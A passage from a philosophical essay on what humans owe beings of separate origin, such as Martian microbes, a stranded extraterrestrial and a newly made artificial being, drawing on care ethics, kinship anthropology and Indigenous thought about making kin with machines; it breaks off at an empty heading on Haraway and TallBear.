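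They have a counterexample for Smith, too. If Cleo were his daughter, all three passengers would have intrinsic value, and he couldn't use his criterion to decide whom to save. This is true, but it isn't much of an objection, because on any account of moral standing, equal standing gives no reason to choose one person over another.

### Which microbes should we send?

The cases so far involve microbes with a separate origin that we endanger. Tony Milligan (2016), in *Common origins and the ethics of planetary seeding*, asks instead which microbes we should help. Suppose we could seed another world with microbes from Earth or with microbes from elsewhere in the solar system, whose origin might be separate from ours, but there is room for only one kind. Leaving aside what would be useful to us, would we have any ethical reason to prefer the microbes from Earth?

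The case for preferring life that shares our origin begins with an intuition about the human lineage. If beings much like us lived on some world in the very distant future, many people would care whether they had descended from life on Earth or had merely come to resemble us. A shared origin may be part of what we hope for when we hope that life like ours will continue. A weaker intuition is that we could favour Earth's microbes even if nothing more complicated would ever evolve from them. It depends on the first, presumably because we care about that microbial line only as the one that led to us.

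Milligan thinks someone could defend an appeal to shared origin whether the goal is life like our own or simply microbial life. But he denies that it would be a "silencer", a consideration that leaves competing considerations with no weight. For example, a judge who is offered a bribe shouldn't weigh the money against the prisoner's innocence, because the money should count for nothing. Shared origin wouldn't cancel the other reasons for choosing a microbe in this way.

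Milligan names several of these other reasons, including the likelihood of success. If Earth's microbes had one chance in a hundred of surviving on the new world and the others had an even chance, it would be strange to send ours. Diversity might also favour the others, since our kind of life already has a planet, while theirs might have only one shrinking lake. Another reason is historical justice. If our spacecraft had carried germs into that lake and killed most of what lived there, we might owe the survivors a new home. This last reason will appeal mainly to people who already think that microbes, or communities of them, count morally, because it is hard to see how anyone could make amends to a microbe that has no moral standing.

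Milligan concludes that such choices need practical wisdom, because no one consideration outweighs all the others. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much weight shared origin has, which may be very little. A woman might want her family line to continue the way a novelist wants people to go on reading her books. She could fairly act on that wish, but she wouldn't wrong anyone by giving it up. If our preference for Earth's microbes is like this, we may send them when other things are equal, but we have no duty to.

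The preference also has less force if the new world has microbes of its own. Sending ours would put the native microbes at risk, and wanting our own lineage to continue is a poor reason to destroy another. Mautner would accept a small risk of that destruction, but his position requires shared origin to matter much more than Milligan's argument shows.

### Nature, life and reason

If shared origin counts for so little, value may lie in something that could exist anywhere. In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, the philosopher Holmes Rolston (1986) looks for it in nature's power to create. He thinks humans ought to preserve "projects of formed integrity, wherever found". A project is something, living or not, that natural processes have shaped into a distinct whole with a history, such as a canyon, a volcano or a jumping spider. He thinks looking down on Jupiter because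 it isn't like Earth is much the same mistake as looking down on spiders because they aren't human.

Since almost any rock is a product of nature, Rolston needs a way to decide which ones deserve protection. He suggests asking whether a place has enough character to deserve a proper name. He also gives weight to rarity, history, beauty and continuing creativity, and to whether a place could change how people see the world. So he might let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on the Mare Imbrium, a plain on the Moon, but not in Tycho, a large crater with bright rays. Life from a second genesis would meet several of these criteria well, because it would be rare and still evolving. Our lack of kinship with it wouldn't count against it. Rolston thinks humans are the only species able to value things outside their own lineage that do nothing to support their lives.

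Some of these tests seem to measure how interesting a place is to us, though Rolston insists the value was there before anyone noticed it. Nothing can go well or badly for a crater, so it has no needs for us to meet. Rolston's rules are about leaving things alone, so he could disagree with McKay. Warming Mars to help its microbes would melt ice and change landscapes that Rolston would want to preserve. Someone who thinks microbes have needs and craters don't would have a reason to side with McKay.

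In *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?*, the theologian Ted Peters (2018) doubts that we can derive values from nature, and he criticizes several theories of responsibility for basing their idea of the good on it. Mautner's argument seems open to the same criticism, since he infers what humans should do from how organisms behave. Peters starts instead from the claim that life, and only life, can experience and appreciate the good. He concludes that living creatures have intrinsic value on Earth and elsewhere.

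Peters's appeal to experience supports only part of his conclusion. A bear can enjoy honey, but a bacterium probably enjoys nothing, so the appeal gives a reason to protect the bear but doesn't explain why the bacterium has value. It is also doubtful that only living things could ever experience the good. If the newly made artificial being turned out to enjoy things without being alive, Peters's reason would apply to it better than to a microbe. His argument therefore supports basing moral value on sentience, which doesn't depend on a being's origin.

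In *Manifest Complexity*, Smith (2014) revises the view behind his lifeboat example. He still thinks reason is central to intrinsic value, but now adds sociality and culture because he believes the three tend to evolve together. Good problem-solvers such as primates and crows often live in groups, and dolphins' brains grew much larger relative to their bodies at about the time they became social. A group that can reason together and pass on what it learns will usually outcompete one that can't. Octopuses look like an exception because they are clever but seem to live mostly alone. Smith replies that they may be in the middle of an evolutionary transition, and that recent work suggests they are more social than people thought.

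On this view the stranded extraterrestrial would probably have full intrinsic value, while the Martian microbe would have a lesser kind of value. Smith expects reasoning, social creatures everywhere to reach the same conclusion. They would feel some concern for other things but put creatures like themselves first in a serious conflict. He admits that this agreement wouldn't prove them right, but he thinks it is as close to objectivity as we can get in ethics.

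The agreement Smith predicts among rational, social and cultured beings might equally show that they all share a bias in their own favour. That agreement doesn't exist even on Earth. Rolston, Peters and Randolph, who have all three traits, think that microbes have intrinsic value too.

Smith's criterion is also little help in deciding when we owe care, because it ranks interests that conflict, and feeding the stranded extraterrestrial may not involve a conflict. When a rabbi asked Smith why he based moral value on reason instead of love, he answered that the kind of love that matters requires a sophisticated understanding of social relationships, and therefore reason. That may be true of giving love, but a baby can receive it without understanding relationships. Similarly, an extraterrestrial from a solitary species, with no culture or concept of a host, could still be hungry and need care.

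## How far does an ethics of care reach beyond those we already know?

Some philosophers have built a moral theory, the ethics of care, on relationships like the one between a baby and the people who look after it. The theory grew out of the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982), which described girls and women who thought about moral problems more in terms of responsibilities to particular people than of rights and rules. It suits infants, who need a great deal of care long before they can reason or make agreements. It is less clear what the theory requires of us towards a being that nobody has ever met.

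### When an obligation arises

Nel Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, starts from a relation between "the one-caring" and "the cared-for". The one-caring attends to the cared-for so closely that she takes in how things are for him. Her energy then shifts from her own projects to his needs. Her caring is incomplete until he responds to it, though he needn't repay her. A baby who wriggles with delight in the bath has responded, and so has a student who works happily on his own project.

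Some caring takes no moral effort. When a baby cries at night, its mother feels she must do something, and she also wants to. Noddings calls this natural caring. Ethical caring is needed when the feeling of "I must" is faint, or when the carer is tired or dislikes the person who needs her. She then remembers times when she cared well or others cared for her, and acts as she would at her best. Natural caring comes first in this theory because our desire to be moral comes from valuing caring relations and wanting to remain in them.

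Noddings sets two conditions on obligation. The first is that we have, or could now have, a relation with the other in which he could respond to our care. If so, we must care for him whether or not we feel like it. The second ranks these obligations by how far the relation could grow. A baby who smiles today will talk in a year or two and may one day look after someone else, whereas an animal's responses will stay much the same, so the baby comes first.

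Her discussion of abortion shows how these conditions work. She calls a very early embryo an "information speck", which can't respond and so has no claim of its own, though a woman may hold it sacred because she loves its father. As the fetus becomes more able to respond, the obligation to care for it grows. Once the baby is born, anyone who encounters it must meet it with care, including a mother who feels nothing for it.

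Noddings acknowledges that she chose conditions that would preserve our tenderest feelings, especially those of adults for infants. She thinks a theory that has trouble distinguishing our obligations to babies from our obligations to pigs is in difficulty from the start. Many readers will agree, but a theory designed to fit human feelings may also inherit their bias towards humans.

### The stray cat and the rat

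Noddings pictures each of us at the centre of circles of caring. The people we love are closest to us, and colleagues and acquaintances are further out. Chains connect these circles to people we haven't met. Because Noddings loves her daughter, she is already prepared to care for the man her daughter will marry. A teacher is likewise prepared to care for next year's students.

A stranger may also turn up without any such connection. Noddings admits a caring person dreads this, because the stranger may ask for more than she can give, but once he is there she can't ignore him. In John Steinbeck's *The Red Pony*, an old man named Gitano comes to a ranch hoping to stay, and the rancher, Carl Tiflin, turns him away. Noddings thinks Tiflin felt the "I must" and made himself a worse man by defying it.

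Noddings writes that she has no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, since she couldn't complete that caring without abandoning people she already has to care for. Help can still reach the children through a chain. Those nearest to them must respond and, if they lack the means, must ask the next circle for help, until the request perhaps reaches her. She then has to respond, but she owes the help to the person who asks rather than to the children, and trusts him to pass it on. If a farmer found the stranded extraterrestrial and asked his neighbours for blankets, they would, on this view, owe the blankets to the farmer.

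Noddings thinks everyone shares one duty to animals. Because we can detect a creature's pain, and its relief when we take the pain away, we must relieve pain where we find it and must not cause it without good reason. Any further duties depend on the relations a person happens to have formed. Noddings thinks she owes milk and affection to her cat, Puffy, who asks for them. She also thinks she can't turn away a hungry stray cat, because it comes to her already connected to Puffy. Someone who had never kept a cat might have no such duty.

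Noddings wouldn't feed a rat that came to the same door or check it for wounds, and she would shoot it if she could do so cleanly. She explains that rats have never addressed her as cats do, and that she has no relation with them and doesn't expect to form one. Her refusal even to look for wounds is hard to reconcile with her own rule about relieving pain.

Spiders fare better than rats in Noddings's account. She describes a woman who learns how spiders build their webs, hears legends about them and reads *Charlotte's Web* to her small daughter. Noddings says the woman now has a relation with spiders and must carry them out of the house with some dignity instead of squashing them. But no spider has responded to her any more than the rat did. If stories can create a relation, children who loved *E.T.* might owe more to the first extraterrestrial than children who grew up on *Alien*.

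### Three beings without a chain

The Martian microbe has the weakest claim under these conditions. Noddings talks to her houseplants, picks off their mealy bugs and feels some distress when one droops. The plants flourish, but as far as she can tell they feel nothing in response, so she regards her concern as sensitivity, not ethical obligation. A microbe that multiplied when someone warmed it would be responding as a plant does. Noddings would have us listen carefully to someone who loved Martian microbes, but our obligation would be to that person.

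On Noddings's account, if the extraterrestrial is visibly in pain, we must relieve the pain, as with any animal. She thinks we owe humans more, because our common humanity puts us permanently in potential relation with one another, so nobody may escape an obligation by refusing to enter a relation. We may refuse relations with animals, because they can't care for us in return. The extraterrestrial is a harder case, because it isn't human but might well learn to care for us. Noddings's two conditions concern response and growth, not species, so they seem to require us to treat it more like a human stranger than like a rat.

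Noddings might resist this conclusion. She argues that our main obligations are to humans because morality wouldn't exist without human affection. Morality may come from human affection, but its origin doesn't settle whom we should care for, just as the fact that people invented medicine doesn't make it wrong to treat animals.

She also says that nothing must prevent us from receiving the other's response. Suppose that the visitor shows contentment by giving off a smell too faint for humans to notice. Its hosts would feed it and see no sign that their care made a difference. If this ended their obligation, the visitor would go hungry because humans could not smell its response. It would be better to count the response as possible as long as the hosts might still learn to recognise it.

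Noddings places objects outside ethics because they have no feelings for our care to affect. A newly made artificial being belongs with them only if it has no feelings, and its makers can't tell whether it does. Her treatment of the fetus suggests an answer, since she lets the obligation vary with how probable and how imminent a response is. But we know what a fetus will become because so many have developed before it. The makers of the first artificial being of its kind have no such record, and a smile or a thank-you that they programmed would be weak evidence that it can respond to care.

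### Caring at a distance

*Review Of "Morals From Motives" By M. Slote* (2002) notes that critics have often complained that an ethics of care favours those close to us and ignores strangers. Claudia Card argued in 1990 that we will never know most of the people in the world individually, so an ethics that rests entirely on caring threatens to leave out our moral relations with nearly all of them.

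In *Complexity in Caring and Empathy*, Noddings (2010) describes the pile of appeals on her desk. She feels for the people in them but can give to only some, and anyone who tried to respond to them all would soon be exhausted. She therefore separates what individuals must do from what societies must do together. In later work she gave more importance to "caring about" distant people, which can lead us to support just institutions that let others care for them directly. She also accepts one absolute rule, that we must never deliberately inflict pain, and it applies to people at any distance.

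Exhaustion justifies limiting how much one person must do, but it doesn't explain why distant people would have no claim on her. A doctor who can treat only ten of forty wounded soldiers hasn't wronged the other thirty, but they also had a claim to treatment, and if she had a free hour she would have to treat one of them. Noddings also observes that people relate most easily to those of similar genetic heritage. She doesn't say that they should, only that a moral theory that ignores this tendency is unlikely to be taken seriously. That is advice about persuasion, and it doesn't reduce what people owe to an unrelated being.

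Joan Tronto and Berenice Fisher avoid the problem by defining care much more widely. *Care and the non-human* (May 2023) quotes their definition, which counts as care whatever people do to maintain and repair their "world" and live in it as well as they can. By this definition, an engineer who keeps a city's water clean is caring for thousands of people she will never meet. Tronto and Fisher also divide care into several phases, ending with the response of those who receive it, which helps to show whether the care has worked. Noddings seems to place this response before the obligation to care, but Tronto and Fisher needn't.

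But the definition describes an activity without specifying who has a claim to benefit from it. May takes the "world" to include animals, the environment, political systems and precious objects. On this reading, someone who restores a painting is caring for it, though the painting has no moral standing. The definition also refers to our world and how well we live in it. Martian microbes aren't part of that world, and settlers who wiped them out to get clean water might count as maintaining it. A town that locked up the extraterrestrial to protect itself could also claim to be maintaining its world, unless its people already saw the visitor as part of it.

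### Empathy and attention

In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy*, Michael Slote ties obligation to empathy. He draws on the psychologist Martin Hoffman's account of how empathy develops. A newborn cries when it hears another baby cry. Older children can feel for people they have only heard or read about, and adolescents can feel for whole groups, such as the homeless. Slote concludes that we can care about people we will never meet. He holds that an act is wrong if it shows a lack of the concern that someone with fully developed empathy would feel. Such a person feels more for a child drowning in front of her than for one starving abroad, so Slote thinks we owe the distant child less, though it would still be wrong to ignore that child completely.

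Slote's view handles distant humans better than Noddings's does, but it has difficulty with strange beings. The photograph experiments by Miralles and colleagues suggest that people empathise less with species that look less like them. If our obligations depend on how much we empathise, we would owe less to an extraterrestrial that looked like a sea squirt than to one that looked like E.T.

Slote could answer that people with mature empathy see past appearances. In one of his examples, we feel sad for a man enjoying himself at a party because we know, though he may not, that he is dying of cancer. But we can do this because we know what cancer does to people, and we may not know what is bad for the visitor. We could instead say that a person with ideal empathy would somehow feel as much for each being as its needs warranted. In that case the needs would determine what we owe, and empathy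 would only be our way of responding to them.

Josephine Donovan, writing in the Journal for Critical Animal Studies (2013), puts more weight on what animals communicate. She considers Peter Singer's story of a woman who told him that she loved animals while offering him a ham sandwich. The French philosopher Anne Le Goff defends the woman against the charge of hypocrisy, arguing that her history with her own dog gives her obligations to it that she doesn't have to an unknown pig. Donovan accepts that the woman may owe her dog more, but denies that this justifies killing the pig. She complains that nobody in the discussion has considered what the pig wants, although animals make their wishes plain enough when they run away, bite or scream.

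On this view, Noddings's rat has addressed her after all, because it communicates something by running away. It mainly communicates that it wants us to leave it alone, which gives us a better reason for restraint than for care. But a rat dragging a broken leg also shows that it needs help.

In *Caring for Animals*, Donovan (2017) holds that we have responsibilities to every creature we can communicate with, however unlike us it is. We understand them mostly by analogy. If a dog yelps and licks a cut, I infer that the dog is in pain because I know how I would feel with such a cut. Donovan admits that this becomes harder the more a creature differs from us, but thinks even insects and fish respond to danger in ways we can recognise.

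We might not be able to understand an extraterrestrial at all. The Veterinarian's *Vet Ethics* cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's doubt, which Donovan also discusses, that we could understand a lion even if it could talk. If moral standing depends on communication, an extraterrestrial whose signals nobody could read would lack standing until someone deciphered them, and would then gain it without having changed. Donovan could reply that communication only has to be possible in principle. Her test also covers only living creatures, so it excludes an artificial being that told us clearly and truthfully what it needed, which seems arbitrary in a theory about listening.

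Carol Adams and Lori Gruen add that we may already be involved with animals we have never met. In *The feminist ethics of care*, Adams quotes an essay she wrote with Gruen, in which they say that care ethics must look at relations of power as well as affection. The woman who served the sandwich didn't know the pig in it, but she paid for its death. Not knowing the pig can't excuse her, because she takes part in a relation that harms it.

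Gruen calls her approach entangled empathy. In the interview *Entangled empathy and a rescued rat* (2015), she says it begins when we acknowledge that we are "already in relationships with all sorts of other animals", and that most of these relationships are not very good. We then try to improve them by attending to the animals' needs, interests and vulnerabilities. *What an [En]tangled Web We Weave* gives the example of bats. We can try to imagine being a bat, but Gruen also wants us to recognise that we are already in relationships with bats and have to respond to their needs.

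Gruen's starting point works well for the extraterrestrial's first night. Once it is stranded, what we do will largely decide whether it lives, so we are in a relation of power with it before anyone has grown fond of it. Engster (2006), in *Care ethics and animal welfare*, also connects duties of care with dependence, though he denies that we have an absolute obligation to care for animals. But Gruen's starting point doesn't help with a being we have never affected. We aren't entangled with the Martian microbes until a spacecraft reaches them, but we have to decide before launch whether to sterilise the spacecraft.

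### People who don't exist yet

Care ethicists face a similar problem with people who will live centuries from now. Noddings thinks we can be prepared to care for future generations, who are linked to us by a chain through our children, and that this should lead us to live "conservatively". But she insists that "obligation can only arise on encounter". She objects to piling up nuclear waste because it endangers people alive now. If a company buried waste in containers that would leak after five hundred years, she would find it hard to say that it had violated an obligation to anyone who later drank the contaminated water.

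In *Care Ethics and Obligations to Future Generations* (2019), Thomas Randall tries to extend care ethics to people who don't exist yet. Philosophers who base justice on cooperation struggle to explain what we owe future people, who can't do anything for us in return. Randall points out that many of us want to protect them anyway, simply because we care what happens to them. They also depend on what we do, and care ethicists usually study this kind of one-sided dependence. The obstacle is that future people can't respond to us, so Randall proposes that we relate to them in imagination, by thinking of them as people with lives and needs that our choices will affect.

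Suppose an engineer is choosing where to bury the waste. She imagines a family who will live above the site in five hundred years and draw water from a well. She pictures their relief if the water is clean and their anger if their children fall ill, and she picks a safer site though it means more work. She resembles Noddings's carer in attending to others, putting their needs ahead of her convenience and considering how they would respond.

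Yet an imagined response can't correct the engineer. If a father feeds a baby that is cold rather than hungry, it keeps crying and he soon learns of his mistake. The family at the well can't tell the engineer that she has misjudged them. This may not matter much with future humans, since she can be confident that they will need clean water. But that confidence rests on their being the same kind of creature as she is, with bodies that work like hers.

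We have much less to rely on when we can't imagine a being's form of life. We would probably assume it felt and needed what we do. We might think the extraterrestrial was lonely when its kind prefer to live alone, or wrap it in blankets when it needed to lose heat. Once it was here, we could at least learn from its reactions that we were wrong. We couldn't learn even that much about unknown beings on a planet that our probes may disturb long before anyone visits.

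A defender of Randall could say that we need only imagine that some things are good for the extraterrestrial and others bad, and that it may not want what we want, without knowing what it is like to be one. We can imagine this much about almost any being, and it gives us a reason to watch closely, act slowly and avoid steps that we can't reverse. But imagining a response doesn't show that anyone is there to respond, since a child can imagine that her teddy bear is grateful for its supper. We therefore need some other evidence before an imagined relation can support a duty. We can be fairly sure that there will be people in five hundred years, but much less sure that the artificial being has interests, and if it talks fluently we may imagine its feelings too easily.

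The proposal also has trouble with people who don't use their imagination. If the relation exists only because the engineer pictures the family at the well, a director who never thinks beyond the next financial year would owe that family nothing. Most of us would say that he ought to think about them, and if so, he has some duty before he imagines them. The family's dependence on his decision could explain that duty, and imagining them would be his way of finding out what it required.

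### An actual relation or a possible one?

Suppose that the extraterrestrial is lying unconscious in a wood. Several people saw something fall from the sky, but nobody has gone to look. If an obligation of care requires an actual relation, none of them owes the extraterrestrial anything yet, and they can keep it that way by staying at home, like the farmer who never looks inside the hens' shed. Anyone who cared enough to go would take on an obligation that the others avoided.

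If a possible relation is enough to create an obligation of care, so many beings qualify that the condition excludes hardly any. Noddings's rat would qualify, because people keep rats as pets and some rats learn to come when called. So would an animal on a planet that our descendants might reach. If we also accept the kind of response that plants give, the Martian microbe would qualify too.

Noddings tries to avoid both results by requiring the potential for a relation now. This requirement includes a baby we are about to meet and excludes people who will live centuries from now. But what we can do now depends on our technology. When *Caring* came out in 1984, a hungry child on another continent could seldom answer us directly. Today we could talk to such a child on a video call, send money during the call and see the child smile. If this brings the child within our obligations, then our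 obligations expand with every new phone connection, even though the child was just as hungry before.

Perhaps the people near the wood have only a duty to go and look, and a full obligation of care begins when they find someone. This is sensible, and probably how most of us would judge them. But when they set out, they have no relation with the visitor and don't even know it exists. Their reason to go is that someone may be lying there hurt and they are close enough to help.

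The philosopher Thaddeus Metz instead bases a being's moral standing on its capacity to take part in certain relations with us, whether or not it ever does. This would probably include the extraterrestrial visitor and exclude the microbe. But this capacity belongs to the being itself, as the capacity to suffer does, so the visitor would have it even while lying alone in the wood.

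## Can people make kin of an unrelated being?

The extraterrestrial in the wood has no relatives on Earth, but people could make it a relative. People already adopt children, marry into families they have never met, and hold ceremonies that turn strangers into brothers. If the people who found the extraterrestrial adopted it, the lack of common ancestors might matter as little as it does between adoptive parents and their child. Whether that is possible depends partly on what kinship is, which anthropologists have debated for decades.

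### Is kinship always about birth?

For about a century, most anthropologists assumed that kinship everywhere was about reproduction. David Schneider, in *A Critique of the Study of Kinship* (1984), argued that they, himself included, were projecting onto other peoples a Western belief that blood is thicker than water. On the Pacific island of Yap he had translated the word *citamangen* as "father", but he later decided he had assumed what he should have investigated. The tie seemed to depend heavily on land, and on the work and respect that the younger person gave in return for it. The Yapese attached little importance to who had fathered whom. Schneider thought anthropologists should ask of each people whether it has kinship in the Western sense at all.

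In a 2013 book, Marshall Sahlins defined kinship without biology, as "mutuality of being". Allegra Laboratory's *What Kinship Is and Is Not* explains this as meaning that a relative's fortunes and fate are an essential part of one's own. Birth is only one way of becoming kin under this definition, and Sahlins's other examples include sharing a name and eating together. On the Fijian island of Moala, he once asked a man whether he would go to a relative or someone unrelated for something he needed. The man said he would go to the relative, but if the relative refused and the unrelated man gave it to him, he would know that the unrelated man was really his relative.

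Warren Shapiro (2013), in *The Nuclear Family and Its Derivations*, replies that this was a figure of speech, as when a beggar who gets a dollar says "You're a real brother!" The remark makes sense only to someone who already knows what relatives are. Moalans also distinguish "true relatives", who descend from the same grandparents, from distant ones. Shapiro finds this pattern in many places. The Mae Enga of highland New Guinea use their word for "father" for all the men of the father's generation in the local group, but single out one of them as father "without a doubt". In wartime a man avoids fighting his closest brothers, though he will fight men he merely classes as brothers. So we can infer little from a kin term alone about how much one person owes another.

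In *Kinmaking, progeneration, and ethnography*, Robert Wilson (2022) defends a more careful version of this reply. He accepts that people can be kin without a genealogical tie, but thinks they build such kinship on and around ties of birth. Some anthropologists have taken the high rate of adoption in Hawaii to show that birth matters little there. Wilson, following Shapiro, answers that the adopters are usually close relatives of the child's birth family, and that everyone knows it. He also argues that birth can matter to kinship even if its meaning varies between cultures, so Sahlins is wrong to conclude from that variation that birth doesn't make people kin.

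Shapiro and Wilson are probably right that the idea of kinship comes from ties of birth. Sahlins himself observes, as Andrew Shryock (2013) points out in *It's this, not that*, that people who become kin after birth still get what look like genealogical names, such as "aunt" or "brother". But that origin doesn't make the duties of these later kin any less real. Early banknotes were promises to pay in coin, and someone who owed money in notes was still in debt. People may likewise have learned what a parent is from mothers who gave birth, and then expected adoptive parents to meet the same duties.

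The model of kinship affects how well a newcomer fits. A human baby can fill the role of a daughter completely, but a visitor that never slept and lived for four hundred years would fill it only loosely. Its new family would have to work out which of a daughter's claims on them made sense for it.

### Who takes part, and what each side owes

When a couple adopts a baby, they take on the full obligation of care, and a court or community recognises the adoption. The baby takes no part in the decision and owes nothing yet. The couple's parents become grandparents, though they had no say. Most American states require a child's consent to adoption from about the age of twelve or fourteen. So people can make kin of someone who can't agree to it, but she should have a say once she can understand what is happening.

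Kinship can also grow out of hospitality. The Jordanian Bedouin with whom Shryock lived treated him as a son and brother, though everyone knew he was neither. His host's brother took in Shryock's wife, so the couple became the children of two brothers, which is considered the best kind of marriage there. They told him that a guest becomes "one of us" after forty days. Yet they also told him that certain cousins in the next village weren't true members of the tribe, because it had taken in their ancestors several generations earlier. It would be rude, they said, to mention this in front of the cousins. A stranded extraterrestrial might need care well before forty days had passed, but Bedouin hosts feed a stranger on the first evening, so their hospitality doesn't depend on kinship.

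The Lakota have a ceremony for making relatives, the *huŋká*. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) quotes the ethnographer J. R. Walker's description of it. The ceremony gives two people a particular relationship to each other and also relates them to everyone else who has been through it. It requires presents and a feast. Anyone who wants to take part should first consider whether he can provide for the feast, then give away all his possessions for the occasion and ask his relatives and friends to give on his behalf. Afterwards the two people owe each other generosity above all, and the ceremony makes the candidate show some at the start.

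Marriage creates duties between whole groups. Mae Enga men marry women from clans with which their own clan also goes to war. When fighting breaks out, a man may refuse to attack the clan of his mother's brother, or may try to warn his relatives there. His uncle can benefit from the marriage even if he didn't choose it.

Practices that make kin, such as adoption, marriage and feasts, could give particular people strong duties towards an unrelated being, but nobody has to take part in them. If every family near the wood declined to make the extraterrestrial a relative, this kind of kinship would give none of them a reason to feed it.

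### In-laws and an elder brother

The Anishinaabe, whose homelands lie around the Great Lakes, tell stories of marriages between humans and animals. In *Enlarging the Ethical Imperative*, Callicott (2023) discusses several that William Jones collected in the early twentieth century, including "The Woman Who Married a Beaver". Such marriages make humans and animals in-laws, who can visit each other and exchange gifts. The animals give their flesh and fur, which they have in abundance, and the humans give tobacco, knives and combs. Each side also owes the other respect. In another story, a young moose ignores his father's warning and scorns the hunters who have come to visit. His parents go home with the hunters and return with wonderful things, but he gets nothing.

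In-laws don't need a common ancestor, so a marriage of this kind could in principle relate humans to a people from another planet. But the obligation between these in-laws is not quite one of care. The hunters kill beavers respectfully and give something in return, but they don't look after hungry ones. In the story the dead beavers come back to life and go home with their presents, so dying harms them much less than it harms a real beaver in a trap.

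Humans also tell both families' sides of the story. An Anishinaabe hunter might answer that beavers speak for themselves, by letting respectful people catch them and keeping away from those who insult them. Someone who doesn't believe this can still learn from the stories not to waste or mock what he kills, but he will doubt that the beavers agreed to the exchange. Callicott himself says that the time of these "Old Ways" is long past for most people now living.

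In the Hawaiian story of Hāloa, kinship comes from birth. Noelani Arista, a Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian) historian, tells it in her part of *Making Kin with the Machines*. Wākea, the broad sky, and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani, who generates the stars, had a stillborn son, Hāloa. The *kalo*, or taro plant, grew from his buried body. His parents gave their next son the same name. The younger brother tended the plant, and it has fed Hawaiians ever since. They still avoid arguing when *poi*, a food made from taro, is on the table.

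People care for their elder brother by tending the taro, and he cares for them by feeding them. But the taro is a brother because it has the same parents, so it isn't obvious how the story could include a being from outside the family.

Origins matter in a similar way in the Aboriginal Australian societies that *Rethinking Relations and Animism* discusses. A human group there is kin to its own totemic species, and each such group began separately, through the work of its own ancestor from the Dreaming, the time of creation. This kinship doesn't follow the biological family tree, on which all people are equally related to kangaroos, but it still depends on where a being comes from.

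### Machines in the circle of relations

In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite reply to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. They object that Ito still puts human flourishing first, and propose a "circle of relationships" that would include artificial intelligence. They draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought in turn, and stress that none of them speaks for a whole community. Their arguments are quite different, though they disagree less with one another than with Ito.

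Arista begins with a pun on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land. She suggests thinking of AI as "ʻĀIna", which people would treat as they treat whatever nourishes and supports them. She says people now imagine AI as a tool or slave that adds to its developers' *mana*, or power and prestige. In her view, such a one-sided relationship upsets *pono*, or right balance, among humans as well as between humans and machines.

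Her comparison works best for machines that benefit people, as taro does. A newly made artificial being that was no use to anyone might still have needs, but the comparison with nourishing land gives us little reason to meet them. Arista could appeal instead to *pono*, which she says takes account of the good of everyone in the relationship. But then the makers would have to find out whether anything is good for the being.

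Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, starts from *wahkohtowin*, the state of being related to others. The Cree language classes things as animate or inanimate, but a thing's class can change. Some toys, for example, become animate when a child plays with them. A record player is animate, but a record or a radio isn't. Pechawis says everything, animate or inanimate, has a place in the circle of kinship.

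Pechawis asked Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge, whether Cree people would accept AIs into their circle of relatives. Goulet began with how they would address them. An AI younger than the speaker would be *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister, and an older one might be *nimis*, an older sister. When Pechawis asked whether he would accept one into his own circle, Goulet said "yes, but with a proviso". He would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild, as most people would. So he would treat even relatives differently from one another, and might treat an AI relative differently again. He also thought many Cree people would flatly refuse to accept AIs.

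Pechawis and his wife gave a dinner in early 2018 where most of the guests were Native, from several nations. Most of them opposed accepting AI as kin, some so vehemently that it surprised him. One guest wrote afterwards of being cautious because AI "has been advanced already as exploitative, capitalist technology". Pechawis calls these fears well grounded, but still concludes from Cree understanding that the machines are kin.

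The guest objects mostly to the people who make AI. We wouldn't usually turn a child away because her parents were thieves, so this objection may not count against the machine itself. It could still be a good reason not to give the makers the respectability that comes with kinship. Pechawis also assumes, as science fiction writers often do, that the AIs he welcomes are conscious, but the makers of our artificial being can't tell whether it is.

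Kite, a Lakota artist, tries to avoid asking which beings are intelligent enough to deserve relationships, a question she says is irrelevant from a Lakota point of view. In this view, stones are ancestors that see, know and speak, and want to help. Spirits come from the stars, through a powerful being called Tákuškaŋškaŋ. Humans can draw spirits out of things but can't create them, so no engineer could give a machine its spirit. Kite asks whether machines already have spirits from elsewhere. She adds that people who form a relationship with AI also form one with the minerals in it and the mines they came from.

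In Gabriella Garcia's interview *There Is No “Artificial” Intelligence*, Kite describes a Lakota "good way" of making things, which would begin with the raw materials. Garcia mentions coltan, an ore used in electronics, whose mining has contributed to civil war and terrible abuses of people. A buyer who took Kite's view seriously would have to ask where the metal came from. But an obligation of care also requires some idea of what a being needs. Even if a stone and a stranded extraterrestrial are both relatives, only the extraterrestrial would obviously be worse off without food.

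All these arguments fit an account of respect that Lewis and colleagues take from the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr. For Deloria, respect combines self-discipline with a willingness to seek communication and covenants with other forms of life, on terms agreeable to both sides. Self-discipline here means that people and their communities accept that they must act responsibly towards other forms of life, which they can do without a partner. A space agency could practise it by cleaning its spacecraft for the sake of Martian microbes that will never communicate with anyone. A covenant does require a partner, and the extraterrestrial might become one once it and its hosts had learned to understand each other.

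Lewis and colleagues also say that Indigenous kin networks are anchored in particular "territories, genealogies, and protocols". The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which grew partly out of their essay, explains protocol as guidelines for starting, maintaining and developing relationships, whether with people or with animals, rocks and wind. The group thinks developers who believe they are building a product are really building a relationship, and should attend to it. Its members, who came from communities in Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific, deny that there is a single Indigenous perspective and leave open whether AI should join the circle of kin at all.

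Some later work is more concerned with who controls AI than with whether AI is a relative. In *Abundant Intelligences* (2024), Lewis, Hēmi Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez describe a programme to design AI from Indigenous knowledge, with research groups rooted in particular communities. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has built speech-recognition tools from recordings of Māori speakers. It shares the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that permits only uses that benefit Māori. These projects create strong duties, but mainly to the people whose knowledge and voices are used to build the AI.

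### Haraway and TallBear

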